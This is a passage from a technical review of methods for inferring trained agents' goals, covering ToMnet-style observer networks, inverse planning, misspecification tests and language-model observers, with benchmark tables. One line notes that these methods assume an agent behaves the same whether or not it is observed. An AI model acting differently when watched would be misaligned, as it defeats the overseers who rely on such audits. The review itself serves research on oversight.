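No method that gives each object a fixed score could achieve a divergence below 0.092, even if it used every agent's own choices. The full method closed more than three-quarters of the gap between a uniform guess and that limit. On the whole data set, it picked the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear-cut pairs. When Brown and Young left out the episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the figure fell to 79 per cent. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted agents with two, with a divergence of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a uniform guess.

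These results are strong for a method with 57 fitted numbers, but they come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. Every goal was an object. Brown and Young expect that shape was important because of the type of network they used.

### Training on a wider range of agents

The obvious remedy for missing goals is to add more goals to the training population. In a parking task, Shamir and Mirsky found that their recogniser became more accurate on new goals when they trained it on more goals. They also warn that it may fail to recognise goals in any part of the environment that the training recordings didn't cover. Training on more destinations evidently helps a recogniser identify new destinations of the same sort, but there is no comparable evidence that it helps with goals of avoiding something or keeping something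 in a certain state.

A second possibility is to train the observer on agents that researchers have deliberately allowed to learn unintended goals. Brown and Young did not train an observer network, but their agents would suit one. They have more than twice as many agents as the 120 that Rabinowitz and colleagues used to train ToMnet in its main experiment with trained agents, and the code and data are public. The labels would also be better than labels based on reward, because Brown and Young measured what each agent pursues when it has a choice.

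One could give the observer recordings of an agent in its training mazes and have it predict which of two objects the agent will choose elsewhere. To test novel goals, one would exclude every agent that had ever trained on a cross from the observer's training population and use those agents only for testing. The observer would also need a different input from ToMnet's, because one grid for each kind of object leaves no way to represent an unfamiliar object. Separate grids for colours and shapes would represent a green cross as a new combination of familiar features, which makes the problem more like predicting a new mix of known preferences.

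Such an observer might learn which mistakes reinforcement learning tends to produce, which could be very useful. But it would still be learning from agents that seek coloured objects in small mazes, so success there would be weak evidence that it could predict other kinds of goals.

### Letting the observer doubt its list

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) adds to inverse planning a way to detect when a person's objective is missing from the set the robot considers. A robot arm carries cups to a table and infers from a person's demonstrations how the person wants it done. It considers objectives that combine three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop.

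The designer usually fixes β, but Bobu and colleagues made the robot infer it together with the objective. If some objective on the list explains the demonstration, a high β fits best. If none does, the demonstration looks like a series of mistakes under every objective, so a low β fits best. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input.

The method behaved as intended in the examples. From a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right objective and the highest available β. From a person's noisier demonstration, it inferred the same objective with a lower β. The researchers then generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, an objective that was not on the robot's list. The robot spread its probability almost evenly over the listed objectives and favoured the lowest values of β.

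The same change helps in the line example. Here β is either 1 or 0 (random movement), with equal priors. After three steps left, the probability of A is 0.86 and the probability that β is 0 is 0.27. By the time the agent reaches C, the probability that β is 0 has risen to 0.87 and the probability of A has fallen to 0.57, whereas with a fixed β the probability of A stayed at 0.999.

A low β means only that no goal on the list, combined with this model of planning, explains the behaviour well. An agent that walks six steps in a straight line can get a low β, though it is hardly moving at random. ToMnet's wall followers might also get a low β, even if their goals were on the list.

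Bobu and colleagues point out a more basic limit. If a person wants something that isn't on the robot's list of objectives, but a listed objective still explains the current input fairly well, the robot will mistake the missing objective for slight noise. This happens more often as the list gets longer and more flexible, because some listed objective will nearly always come close. Only more, and more varied, input can reveal that no single listed objective explains all of it.

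### Recognising an unfamiliar agent

The observer can measure surprise only once it has a prediction to compare with what the agent did, but it can check the embedding as soon as it has some past episodes. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) presents such a check for networks that estimate the parameters of scientific models. Their layout is similar to ToMnet's. One network summarises the data as a short list of numbers, and another turns the summary into a posterior.

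The researchers add a term to the loss that pushes the summaries of the training data towards a standard bell curve in every dimension. After training, they compare the summaries of new data with those of data simulated from the assumed model. The test flags the new data if the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. ToMnet's information bottleneck pushes character embeddings towards the same bell curve, so a version of this test should be easy to add.

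One of their experiments shows how the test can fail. The task was to estimate two averages from noisy data, and two summary numbers were enough. A network with two summary numbers detected data from a different prior but missed a change in the amount of noise. A network with four detected both. The task didn't require information about the amount of noise, so nothing in training made the smaller network record it.

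If an observer network's embedding records only which of four objects an agent ended up at, it may place an agent with an unfamiliar goal among agents with familiar ones. Compressing the embedding makes it easier to read but can remove the evidence that an agent is new. Keeping more information has a drawback too, because the network with four summary numbers made larger errors on the data with unfamiliar noise.

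Checking whether the output looks sensible is no substitute for a formal test. In an experiment on reaction times, Schmitt and colleagues replaced a tenth of the responses with unusually fast or slow ones. The network's posteriors then differed considerably from those of a slower standard method, although the two had agreed on clean data. The researchers warn that such posteriors can look legitimate. Their test has little power with very few data sets, but five were enough in an application to the spread of COVID-19. An observer might be able to use several past episodes of the same agent as the data sets for a similar test.

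Another option is to make the network less sensitive to odd data. Kühmichel and colleagues describe training on simulations with deliberately added outliers, which makes the network much more robust but somewhat less accurate. This might stop a few strange steps from ruining an otherwise good inference. It seems less suitable for an agent with a new goal, because the strange steps are then the most informative part of the recording.

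Comparing several separately trained networks helped to expose errors in the studies of amortised inference, but it is less effective at detecting missing goals. Networks that were all trained on agents that want A or B will all give A a probability of about 0.999 as the agent walks towards C. They may disagree further from the training data, where each has to extrapolate, but their agreement is not evidence that the agent's true goal was among those in training.

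An observer could combine these signals and predict no goal when the recent surprise or the distance from familiar embeddings exceeds a threshold. The threshold could be, for example, the level that only 1 per cent of held-out agents of familiar kinds exceed. This limits false alarms but does not show how many unfamiliar agents the observer would miss. Measuring that requires agents whose goals were kept out of training, and none of the studies of surprise and detection described here tested an observer network on such agents.

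### Goals that no observer can tell apart

During the first three steps of the walk to C, an agent that wanted A would have acted in the same way. If two goals give every action the same probability in every environment the observer has watched, the evidence D is equally likely under both, and Bayes' rule reduces to

P(g₁ | D) / P(g₂ | D) = P(g₁) / P(g₂).

If two goals produce the same behaviour in the observed environments, watching the agent doesn't change the observer's odds between them. More recordings from those environments, a better network or a better planner won't help. The CoinRun agents in their training levels are an example. Doering and colleagues note more generally that any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of beliefs and desires.

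A different environment can distinguish the two goals. If the agent on the line starts at −4, A is to its right and C is to its left. With equal priors for A and C, a single step left gives C a probability of 0.88, whereas the two goals were equally likely after three steps from 0. A few situations in which the suspected goals lead to different actions are therefore often more useful than many more ordinary recordings. To choose these situations, someone has to suspect the right goals first, although varied test environments can sometimes reveal a difference that nobody had in mind.

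When no test can separate the candidate goals, the observer has to rely on its prior, which knowledge of the training history can improve. In mazes where the only object is a red cross, behaviour can't show whether an agent is after red things or crosses. The fitted numbers from Brown and Young strongly favour crosses, and an observer trained on a population like theirs could learn the same tendency from examples. A particular agent with that history could still be an exception.

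All these methods also assume that an agent acts the same way whether or not anyone is observing it.

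## Networks combined with explicit mental states or with a planner

An observer network predicts quickly, but its embeddings have no labels, and it has no planner to use in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers have tried to fix these weaknesses in two ways. Some make the network estimate an agent's beliefs and desires as separate, named quantities and predict the goal from those. Others use the network only to generate likely goals, then check them with a model of planning.

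### Predicting a goal from beliefs and desires

Doering and colleagues used named quantities for their simulated pedestrians, in a design called Structured Machine Theory of Mind. A pedestrian picks an activity, then one of the four places for it, and takes a route close to the shortest one. All 24 places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe some are closed, and never sets out for those. For example, a hungry pedestrian might normally choose among the four places to eat with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If this pedestrian believes the first is closed, the probabilities for the other three become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

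Two lists of 24 numbers describe a pedestrian's mental state. The desire list, π, gives the probability of each destination based on preferences alone. The belief list, b, has a 1 for each place the pedestrian thinks is open and a 0 for each place they think is closed.

The network starts with the three transformers described earlier. They summarise ten past walks as z_d, five recent walks as z_r, and the current walk so far as z_τ, with 64 numbers in each summary. The network then computes

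π̂ = softmax(W_d z_d + c_d),

b̂ = σ(W_b [z_d, z_r] + c_b),

goal scores = MLP([π̂, b̂, z_τ]).

Here the Ws and cs are learned weights, and square brackets join lists end to end. Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, σ turns each score into a separate probability, and MLP is a small two-layer network. The belief estimate uses both past and recent walks so that it can reflect changes in habit.

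In the last line, past walks can affect the predicted goal only through π̂ and b̂, which are 48 numbers with fixed meanings. To predict where a pedestrian would go if they thought the café was closed, a user can set the café's entry in b̂ to 0 and run the last step again. A user can't do this with ToMnet because its embeddings are unlabelled.

The numbers have fixed meanings only because the simulator supplies the correct π, b and goal for every training walk. The loss is

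L = L_goal + L_desire + 5 L_belief,

where L_goal is the surprise at the true goal, L_desire is the divergence between π and π̂, and L_belief is the average surprise over the 24 beliefs. Few places are closed in a pedestrian's mind, so Doering and colleagues also gave those entries five times the weight of the others. After training, the network needs only the walks.

### Comparison with a near-optimal planner

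Doering and colleagues compared the bottleneck network with three other networks and an inverse planner. One network received only the current walk. A second had all three transformers but no labels for beliefs and desires. The third, a matched control, had the same transformers, labels, losses and training settings as the bottleneck network but predicted the goal directly from z_d, z_r and z_τ.

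The planner's prior comes from how often the pedestrian visited each place in the ten past walks, with a small allowance for places not visited. For every step from location u to location v, it uses a version of the Boltzmann formula,

P(v | u, g) ∝ exp(−β × distance from v to g).

This matches how the simulator's pedestrians move, so Doering and colleagues treat the planner as an approximate upper limit on accuracy. The table gives the percentage of destinations that each observer predicted correctly.

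| Observer | Familiar pedestrians and beliefs, half the walk | Whole walk | New pedestrians, unseen beliefs, half the walk | Whole walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current walk only | 28.0 | 44.4 | 27.5 | 43.8 |
| Three transformers, no labels | 31.5 | 45.8 | 28.3 | 41.5 |
| Matched control | 31.5 | 47.9 | 28.8 | 44.9 |
| Bottleneck | 36.3 | 55.6 | 38.0 | 55.9 |
| Inverse planner | 34.8 | 93.1 | 39.8 | 94.2 |

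Halfway through a familiar pedestrian's walk, the bottleneck network was 1.5 points ahead of the planner, or about seven of 480 walks. Many destinations still fit the route at that point, so the prior matters a lot. The planner's prior is crude because ten walks leave at least 14 of the 24 places unvisited. The network has learned from other pedestrians which preferences tend to go together, so it can make a better guess about places a pedestrian hasn't visited recently.

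This advantage didn't carry over to new pedestrians, for whom the planner was 4 points ahead at the halfway mark. Past visits predicted their goals better than those of familiar pedestrians. An observer that used only past visits was right 15.4 per cent of the time for new pedestrians and 12.3 per cent for familiar ones. The network's learned prior may also suit the 15 pedestrians it trained on better than it suits others.

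The gap of nearly 38 points at the end of the walk has a different cause. The planner multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, and by the end, the whole route is usually close to the shortest path to only one destination. The network has no model of movement and averages the embeddings of all the points on the walk, so the last point counts no more than the others and is not marked as the end. The network's accuracy fell from 58.5 per cent with nine-tenths of the walk to 55.6 per cent with all of it.

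Most of this gap comes from how the network encodes a walk, since a rule that named the place where the walk stopped would be right every time. A better encoding would probably remove much of the gap. But the lack of a movement model matters too, because the planner was already ahead by 67.7 per cent to 58.5 with nine-tenths of the walk, before the pedestrian had arrived.

### Whether the bottleneck improves predictions

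The unseen beliefs in the table are two patterns of five closed places that never occurred in training. One combines places to study with places to exercise. The other includes two places that no training pedestrian thought were closed. The bottleneck network's accuracy barely fell, and when given half the walk, it was 9 points more accurate than the matched control for new pedestrians.

The network may appear to handle new beliefs because it makes little use of beliefs, and so is not much affected when they change. In another of the paper's experiments, Doering and colleagues removed the belief estimate altogether, and accuracy on the familiar belief patterns changed by less than 1 point. Removing the desire estimate reduced it substantially.

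The bottleneck network's lead over the matched control is also less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison with five training runs of each network, the control averaged 25.3 per cent and the bottleneck network 19.6. The bottleneck network's results also varied more from run to run. In a version of the simulator where false beliefs were more common, the two were about equal. Doering and colleagues therefore claim that the bottleneck network stays competitive while letting users edit beliefs and desires, not that it is the best predictor.

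### Editing desires and beliefs

To test the edits, Doering and colleagues stopped each walk halfway and changed only one list. Putting all the probability in the desire list on a single activity raised the predicted probability of going to one of that activity's places by an average of 34 percentage points. A milder edit, based on the network's average estimates for pedestrians doing that activity, raised it by about 15 points. The results for new pedestrians were similar.

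Editing beliefs had much less effect. The researchers marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the other places for the same activity as open. The predicted probability of the destination fell, as it should, but by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because pedestrians in the simulator never set out for a place they think is closed. When the researchers averaged the results for each pedestrian, the effect for familiar pedestrians was no longer statistically clear.

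One likely reason is that the summary of the current walk bypasses the two lists. If the pedestrian is already walking towards the café, the network can predict the café from z_τ alone, whatever b̂ contains. Training did little to correct this, because a pedestrian who thought the café was closed would never have been walking there.

The researchers also made the same edits in the simulator and had it choose a new destination. The network's first choice matched the simulator's in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the condition, and the simulator's choice was among the network's top five in 33 to 47 per cent. Even a perfect observer would often be wrong, because the simulator chooses at random among several suitable places. Still, five places picked at random out of 24 would include the right one 21 per cent of the time, so the edited network predicts only roughly what an agent with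 different beliefs would do.

### Detecting false beliefs

The network's belief estimates were right for 76 per cent of the entries. Marking every place as open would be more accurate, at over 86 per cent, because only 13.5 per cent of the entries are closed.

The F1 score is more informative. It combines precision, the share of places marked closed that the pedestrian really thinks are closed, with recall, the share of such places that the network finds:

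F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The network scored 33 per cent. Given the overall accuracy, this implies that it found roughly 44 per cent of the false beliefs and that only about 27 per cent of the places it marked as closed were marked correctly. Marking every place as closed would score 24 per cent, so the network had learned a little about false beliefs.

Exact inference might also do poorly here, because five recent walks can reveal a pedestrian's false belief about a favourite place but provide very little evidence about other places. Suppose a pedestrian normally goes to the library on one walk in ten. Even if they know that it is open, there is a 59 per cent chance that they won't go there on any of the five walks. The absence of visits therefore raises the probability that they think it is closed from 13.5 per cent to only 21 per cent. For a place they normally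 visit on three walks in ten, it would rise to 48 per cent.

Doering and colleagues blame the shortage of closed places in training. In the simulator version with more false beliefs, where 30 per cent of entries were closed, F1 on the test walks rose from 39 to 52 per cent. But marking everything as closed would also score higher in that version, 46 per cent instead of 24. Most of the improvement may therefore come from false beliefs being more common, so it isn't strong evidence that the network became better at detecting them.

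### The fixed list of mental states

The network's lists of goals and beliefs are both fixed. The entries of b cover only whether a place is open, so they can't represent a pedestrian's false belief that the café has moved to another street. The network also treats beliefs as constant during a walk and each walk as having a single destination. Doering and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn new categories from data, or score any candidate place it receives instead of having 24 fixed outputs.

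For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the lack of belief labels is a bigger obstacle. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning (2026)* avoids labels by treating beliefs as hidden variables. It trains a network, with help from a language model, to find beliefs that would explain the observed actions. The network estimates each belief separately, so it can't represent evidence that one of two places is closed when the evidence doesn't show which. Training without labels also makes the result harder to check because, as Doering and colleagues point out, one can't tell whether a network has inferred a belief or just something correlated with it.

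### Suggesting goals for a planner to check

The pedestrian results suggest an easy improvement, which is to use the network's estimates of desires and beliefs as the planner's prior. The planner could then use the route. Doering and colleagues did not test this, but in 2023 Jha and colleagues had combined a network with a planner in a different way, for agents that reason about one another.

In the block-moving game described earlier, the observer has to infer whether Bob is helping or hindering Alice. Alice has 45 possible goals, one for each pair of the ten blocks, and Bob has two possible intentions, so exact inference considers 90 combinations. Adding another agent that reasons about Bob would multiply that number again.

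Jha and colleagues used a planner and exact inference to generate example games, then trained networks to predict the hidden quantities from the actions. One network predicts an agent's goal, and another predicts the state of the world when agents see only part of their surroundings. Jha and colleagues note in the published version that each further level of reasoning needs one more network. Training minimises surprise, as it does for ToMnet, but the training population comes from the same planning model that later checks the network's predictions.

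During a game, the observer works as follows:

1. Draw a few hypotheses from the network's predicted probabilities.
2. For each one, use the planning model to compute how probable the observed actions would be.
3. Give each hypothesis an importance weight, which corrects for how likely the network was to suggest it.
4. Rescale the weights to add up to 1.

Leaving out the world states and nested beliefs, the weight of a goal g is

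w(g) = P(g) × P(actions | g) / q(g | actions),

where q is the probability with which the network suggests g. The numerator is the same as in inverse planning. The division is necessary because a goal that the network favours will turn up more often in the sample. Without it, the network's preference would count as extra evidence.

In the line example, the correct probability for goal A after one step left is 0.88. Suppose a badly trained network suggests A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Out of ten suggestions, about two will be A and eight will be B. Each A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.88 / 0.2 = 2.2, and each B gets 0.5 × 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.075. The weights total 4.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so A's share is 0.88, which corrects the network's error.

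### Accuracy and savings

In the block game, six suggestions from the network were enough to match the accuracy of exact inference, although its top suggestion was right only about 17 per cent of the time. A random guess among the 45 goals would be right 2 per cent of the time. When Jha and colleagues replaced the network's suggestions with random ones, accuracy was much lower. Using more than six suggestions didn't make the observer right more often, but it brought the probabilities closer to the exact ones.

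The second test simulated three cars at an intersection. Each driver wants to go straight, turn left or turn right, and can't see cars hidden by buildings or other cars. A driver who infers that someone hasn't noticed another car should honk. The observer predicts a driver's next action, which can depend on what that driver thinks another driver has seen. With nine hypotheses, the observer was about as accurate as exact inference with 72 hypotheses.

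ToMnet, which predicted the actions directly, became much less accurate as the cars got closer together and their drivers had to take more account of one another. It never correctly predicted a honk. The combined method also beat ToMnet in two situations that had not occurred in training, one with a fourth car on the road and one in which one of the three drivers was not paying attention. As in the block game, however, the method's own planner generated the behaviour being predicted, which favours the combined method.

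Jha and colleagues report 15 times fewer hypotheses in the block game and 8 times fewer in the driving simulation, but they don't report times in seconds. The speed-up in running time depends on how long the networks take and how much of the planning the hypotheses share. The training games also required exact inference, so some of the computation only moved to an earlier stage.

### The limits of importance weighting

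Importance weights can correct a poor set of suggestions only if the right goal is among them. With the badly trained network from the line example, there is a 26 per cent chance that six suggestions will all be B. B then gets a probability of 1, because no other goal was suggested. Drawing more suggestions makes this less likely. Drawing some of them at random from the full list also helps, because every listed goal then has some chance of being suggested.

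Neither remedy helps when the agent's goal is missing from the planning model. As the number of suggestions grows, the weighted answer approaches the result of exact inference with the same model. For the earlier walk to C, with only A and B in the model, exact inference would give A a probability close to 1. The weights correct only for differences between the network and the planning model, so any mismatch between the planning model and the agent remains.

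Adding C to the network's outputs isn't enough, because the planner must also be able to compute how an agent whose goal is C would act. This is easy on the line, but for ToMnet's wall followers it would mean changing the model of behaviour, because their habit isn't a goal.

Before rescaling, the average of the weights estimates the probability of the observed actions under the whole model, and its negative logarithm is the total surprise. High surprise is a warning that the agent may be unfamiliar. Rescaling discards this information, so an observer that might meet unfamiliar agents should record the average first.

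### Rejecting suggestions that don't fit

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler check for a robot that helps someone with housework in a simulated home. The robot has to infer the person's goal, such as putting three plates, three forks and three glasses on the kitchen table. The five kinds of task allow 661 different goals. A network suggests 20 goals, and a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps for each. If the person does something that isn't in the plan for a goal, the robot discards that suggestion. When none are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network suggests another 20.

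Both parts of the method were useful. The robot inferred goals much less accurately when random suggestions replaced the network's. Without the planner's check, it took longer to reach a fairly accurate answer and saved the person less time. The method also worked in two apartments not used in training. In a test with ten human players, it helped about as much as it had with simulated people.

This check is cruder than importance weighting because it counts all the surviving suggestions equally. If the network suggests forks too often, the final answer will also favour forks. On the line, a single step left would eliminate every suggestion of B and give A a probability of 1 instead of 0.88. The robot can recover from a mistake by getting new suggestions from the network, but these can have the same bias.

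### Programs and new goals as suggestions

More recent systems use language models to make the suggestions, so they don't need a fixed list. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also drops the planner. Its system, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs that would produce the behaviour seen so far, then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program gives probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and splits ε equally among the other actions. With five actions and ε = 0.1, each correct prediction multiplies a program's odds by 0.9 / 0.025, or 36, relative to a program that predicted a different action.

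A program can describe a habit as easily as a goal. For example, "Keep the wall on your left" could describe one of ToMnet's wall followers. ROTE was up to 50 per cent more accurate than the methods it was compared with, including a network modelled on ToMnet, and it predicted human players about as well as other people did. However, the artificial agents in its version of the block game followed ten hand-written scripts, which are easy to capture in a short program. The policy of an agent trained by reinforcement learning may have no short description.

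In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept goals as the hypotheses but let the list change during the task. Their system helps a person steer a robot arm. A language model reads a description of the scene and suggests goals, such as opening the oven. The system generates a way of moving towards each goal, then raises the weight of the goals whose movements agree with the person's joystick commands. Once the oven is open, the language model may add the goal of putting food in it. AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, also adjusts which mental states the planning model includes.

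Fu and colleagues state that the robot can help only if the person's true goal is still on its current list of suggestions. If the person's commands don't fit any of the suggestions, the robot stops assisting and returns full control to the person. The observers that always name the nearest goal on their list cannot do this. In a study with 12 people, the system reduced the time they spent steering, so its suggestions were evidently useful. But people at a kitchen table tend to want ordinary things, which a language model can guess from the scene. A trained agent with a misgeneralised goal may pursue something that neither a person nor a language model would suggest.

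## Language models as observers of other agents

Besides suggesting goals for a planner to check, a language model can use a written record of an agent's behaviour to predict the agent's next action or identify its goal directly. This does not require training a population of agents, which was probably the most resource-intensive part of ToMnet. However, the people who wrote the model's training text, and the people they wrote about, still serve as a kind of training population.

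### A prior learned from text

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that such a model can infer properties of a text's likely author, including their beliefs and goals, and that these inferences affect its predictions. This resembles ToMnet in that the weights hold what writers have in common, while the prompt supplies evidence about a particular writer.

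Text describes many more kinds of goal than reaching one of four coloured objects. People write about avoiding things, guarding them, collecting them and putting them back, so a language model can name a goal that no designer listed. However, the probability it gives each goal depends mostly on what people do. A person who runs past monsters to a coin usually wants the coin. A language model shown the CoinRun agents in their training levels would probably name the coin too, and no behaviour in those levels would correct it, because an agent trying to reach the coin and one trying to reach the end of the level act the same way there.

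A biased prior matters less when behaviour distinguishes the goals. In the line example, an observer might start out thinking goal B is 99 times as likely as goal A. Each step left multiplies the odds of A by 7.4, so after three steps A has a probability of 0.80. The steps correct the prior only if the observer updates properly, which language models don't always do.

### Prompting with a record of behaviour

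The simplest method is to give a language model a record of an agent's behaviour in a prompt and ask it about the agent. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this on agents trained by reinforcement learning, and they describe their study as the first to do so. They used seven control tasks, such as driving a car out of a valley and pushing a block with a robot arm. The prompt described the task and listed the agent's recent states, actions and rewards, and the language model had to predict the agent's next action or how the state would change.

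In the car task, the models were right more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random choice among the three actions. Repeating the agent's last action would be a tougher baseline, because a good driver pushes in the same direction for many steps in a row. Accuracy was lower in tasks with more complicated states and actions. A longer record of past steps helped only up to a point, and GPT-4o did best with a single past step, so it apparently learned little about the particular agent. Lu and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the models' existing assumptions about optimal behaviour. Such assumptions make a model badly suited to spotting an agent that learned the wrong thing.

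None of the questions was about the agent's goal, which the prompt revealed. The models are also long out of date, but there seems to be no comparable test of newer ones on trained agents. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) sets a related task, predicting how decisions about the training curriculum will affect a reinforcement-learning policy in the game Craftax. Like Brown and Young's method, it starts from information about the training, without a record of what the agent did.

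*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave four more recent models a proper test of goal recognition, though on scripted behaviour. Each model received the rules of a planning domain, the starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions from a plan. The domains were block stacking, a small campus, parcel delivery and dock-worker robots, and problems had about 14 candidate goals on average. The model had to give every goal a probability and return the most probable one, including any ties. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. The table compares the models with the landmark method, which scores a goal by how many of its necessary steps the agent has completed.

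| Observer | Correct with 10% of the plan (%) | With 50% (%) | With the whole plan (%) | Seconds per problem, whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 598 |

GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on prior knowledge of what people build or deliver and hardly uses the observations. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, did use them but did poorly on long plans. In the dock-worker domain, where plans average 52 actions, it was right 54 per cent of the time when given the whole plan, compared with 93 per cent for the landmark method.

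GPT-OSS scored highly with little evidence partly because of the scoring rule. Given a tenth of the plan, it returned nearly five goals on average. A stricter measure divides the credit among tied goals. On this measure, GPT-OSS scored 54 per cent with half the plan, against 64 per cent for the landmark method, and 94 per cent with the whole plan, against 89 per cent.

The prompt may have hurt some models' performance because it required the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had to give them without first working through the problem. The times also depend on hardware, and the two open models ran on a modest graphics card. Even so, all four models were slower than the landmark method, and much slower than the trained recogniser GRNet, which needed 0.06 seconds on similar problems. The experimenters chose to give the models a fixed list of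 candidate goals, but one can also prompt a model for any goal that would explain the behaviour.

These domains also use meaningful names, such as "truck" and "package". Gusmão and colleagues cite earlier findings that replacing such names with meaningless ones makes language models' planning collapse. The same could happen to a language model observing a trained agent whose environment is a grid of numbers.

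### Hypotheses and likelihoods for inverse planning

If language models know a lot about goals but update badly, an obvious remedy is to take the updating away from them. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, do this with a method they call LAIP:

1. The language model writes 20 hypotheses about what the agent wants.
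2. At each step, a separate call for each hypothesis asks how likely the agent would be to take each available action if that hypothesis were true.
3. Ordinary code applies Bayes' rule to the action that the agent took.

The main test of LAIP has three restaurants in different rooms. The agent starts near an open Chinese restaurant, walks past an open Mexican one until it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that it likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP with GPT-4o gave this hypothesis a probability of 48 per cent. Given the same information, GPT-4o gave it 1 per cent when asked to state the probabilities directly and 12 per cent when a single prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent still turned back, LAIP's probability correctly fell to 0.3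 per cent.

Gelpí and colleagues also had the language model do step 3. The larger models managed this fairly well, but several smaller ones did much better when code did the arithmetic. Across ten routes, the full method with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.94 with an exact Bayesian observer. None of the models that answered directly had a significant correlation with the observer.

AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, hands over more of the work. The language model also decides which hidden quantities matter, for example whether the observer has to consider the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. AutoToM starts with the agent's latest action and a simple model. It adds hidden quantities, then earlier steps, until the utility of the model is high enough:

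U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden quantities).

H is the entropy of the answer, which is 0 when the answer is certain and 0.693 when two options are equally likely. AutoToM stops once U reaches −0.693. With three hidden quantities and two possible answers, this requires one answer to reach a probability of about 0.67.

In one AutoToM example, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts to arrange them. The initial model leaves out the florist's actions and gives a probability of 0.5 that she believes the roses are fresh, so U is −0.733. Adding her action and goal to the model raises the probability to 0.97 and U to −0.195, and AutoToM accepts the answer.

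This stopping rule has a serious weakness for unfamiliar agents, because it rewards certainty without measuring how well the model explains the behaviour. In the earlier walk to C, an observer that considers only A and B gives A a probability of 0.998 after three steps, and AutoToM would immediately accept that answer. Adding the surprise to the utility would be an easy improvement.

Several groups have tested such methods on the MMToM-QA benchmark. In it, a simulated person searches a flat for something, and the observer chooses between two statements about the person's goal or beliefs. The table gives the results for the goal questions, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It includes a third method, from *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025).

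| Observer | Input | Goal questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | Text | 34.0 |
| o3-mini, asked directly | Text | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, asked directly | Text | 51.4 |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | Text | 67.5 |
| Steered Llama 3.1 405B | Text | 72.9 |
| People | Text | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | Text and video | 32.3 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | Text and video | 62.3 |
| Steered Llama 3.1 405B | Text and video | 76.9 |
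| People | Text and video | 88.5 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse than guessing, so they were making a consistent mistake. On one type of question, in which the person's beliefs change during the search, GPT-4 got 3 per cent right, while LAIP, also using GPT-4, got 80 per cent. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored near chance. All the models that answered directly are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may not need this much help.

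The steered model brings back a training population. It uses a large language model to judge how likely each action is under each goal, but corrects these judgements with two copies of a small one:

corrected probability ∝ P_large × P_small, trained / P_small, untrained.

If the small model's training raised its probability for an action from 0.2 to 0.4, the large model's probability for that action doubles before rescaling. The small model was trained on 1,000 simulated episodes of people looking for things in flats. On goal questions with text and video, the correction raised the large model's accuracy from 60 per cent to about 77. The gain carried over to five settings absent from this training, including a medieval castle and outer space, with accuracy on goals still at 75 to 76 per cent. A little training on relevant behaviour therefore helped even a very large model, but it is unclear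 whether the gain would carry over to other kinds of agent.

None of these methods needs a fixed list of goals. In an open-ended test of LAIP, the language model wrote its own hypotheses about a colleague's taste in food and listed things she might do. The colleague, played by another language model, often had to eat something plain because of illness or a lack of choice. LAIP gave two of her real preferences, Thai and Indian food, a combined probability of 37 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when the language model answered directly. But Gelpí and colleagues warn that the hypotheses can be stereotyped, and a goal the language model never suggests still gets zero probability.

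The main drawback is the number of language-model calls. LAIP needs 20 for every observed step, so one 51-step episode of a ToMnet agent would take 1,020 calls. AutoToM averages 30 calls and 11,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, and it limits the number of calls by skipping steps it doesn't need. On MMToM-QA, a version that used every step made 117 calls per question instead of 31 and was only 1 point more accurate. Both methods are far too slow to follow a fast-moving agent, though they would be practical for a single audit.

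### Running a program that imitates the agent

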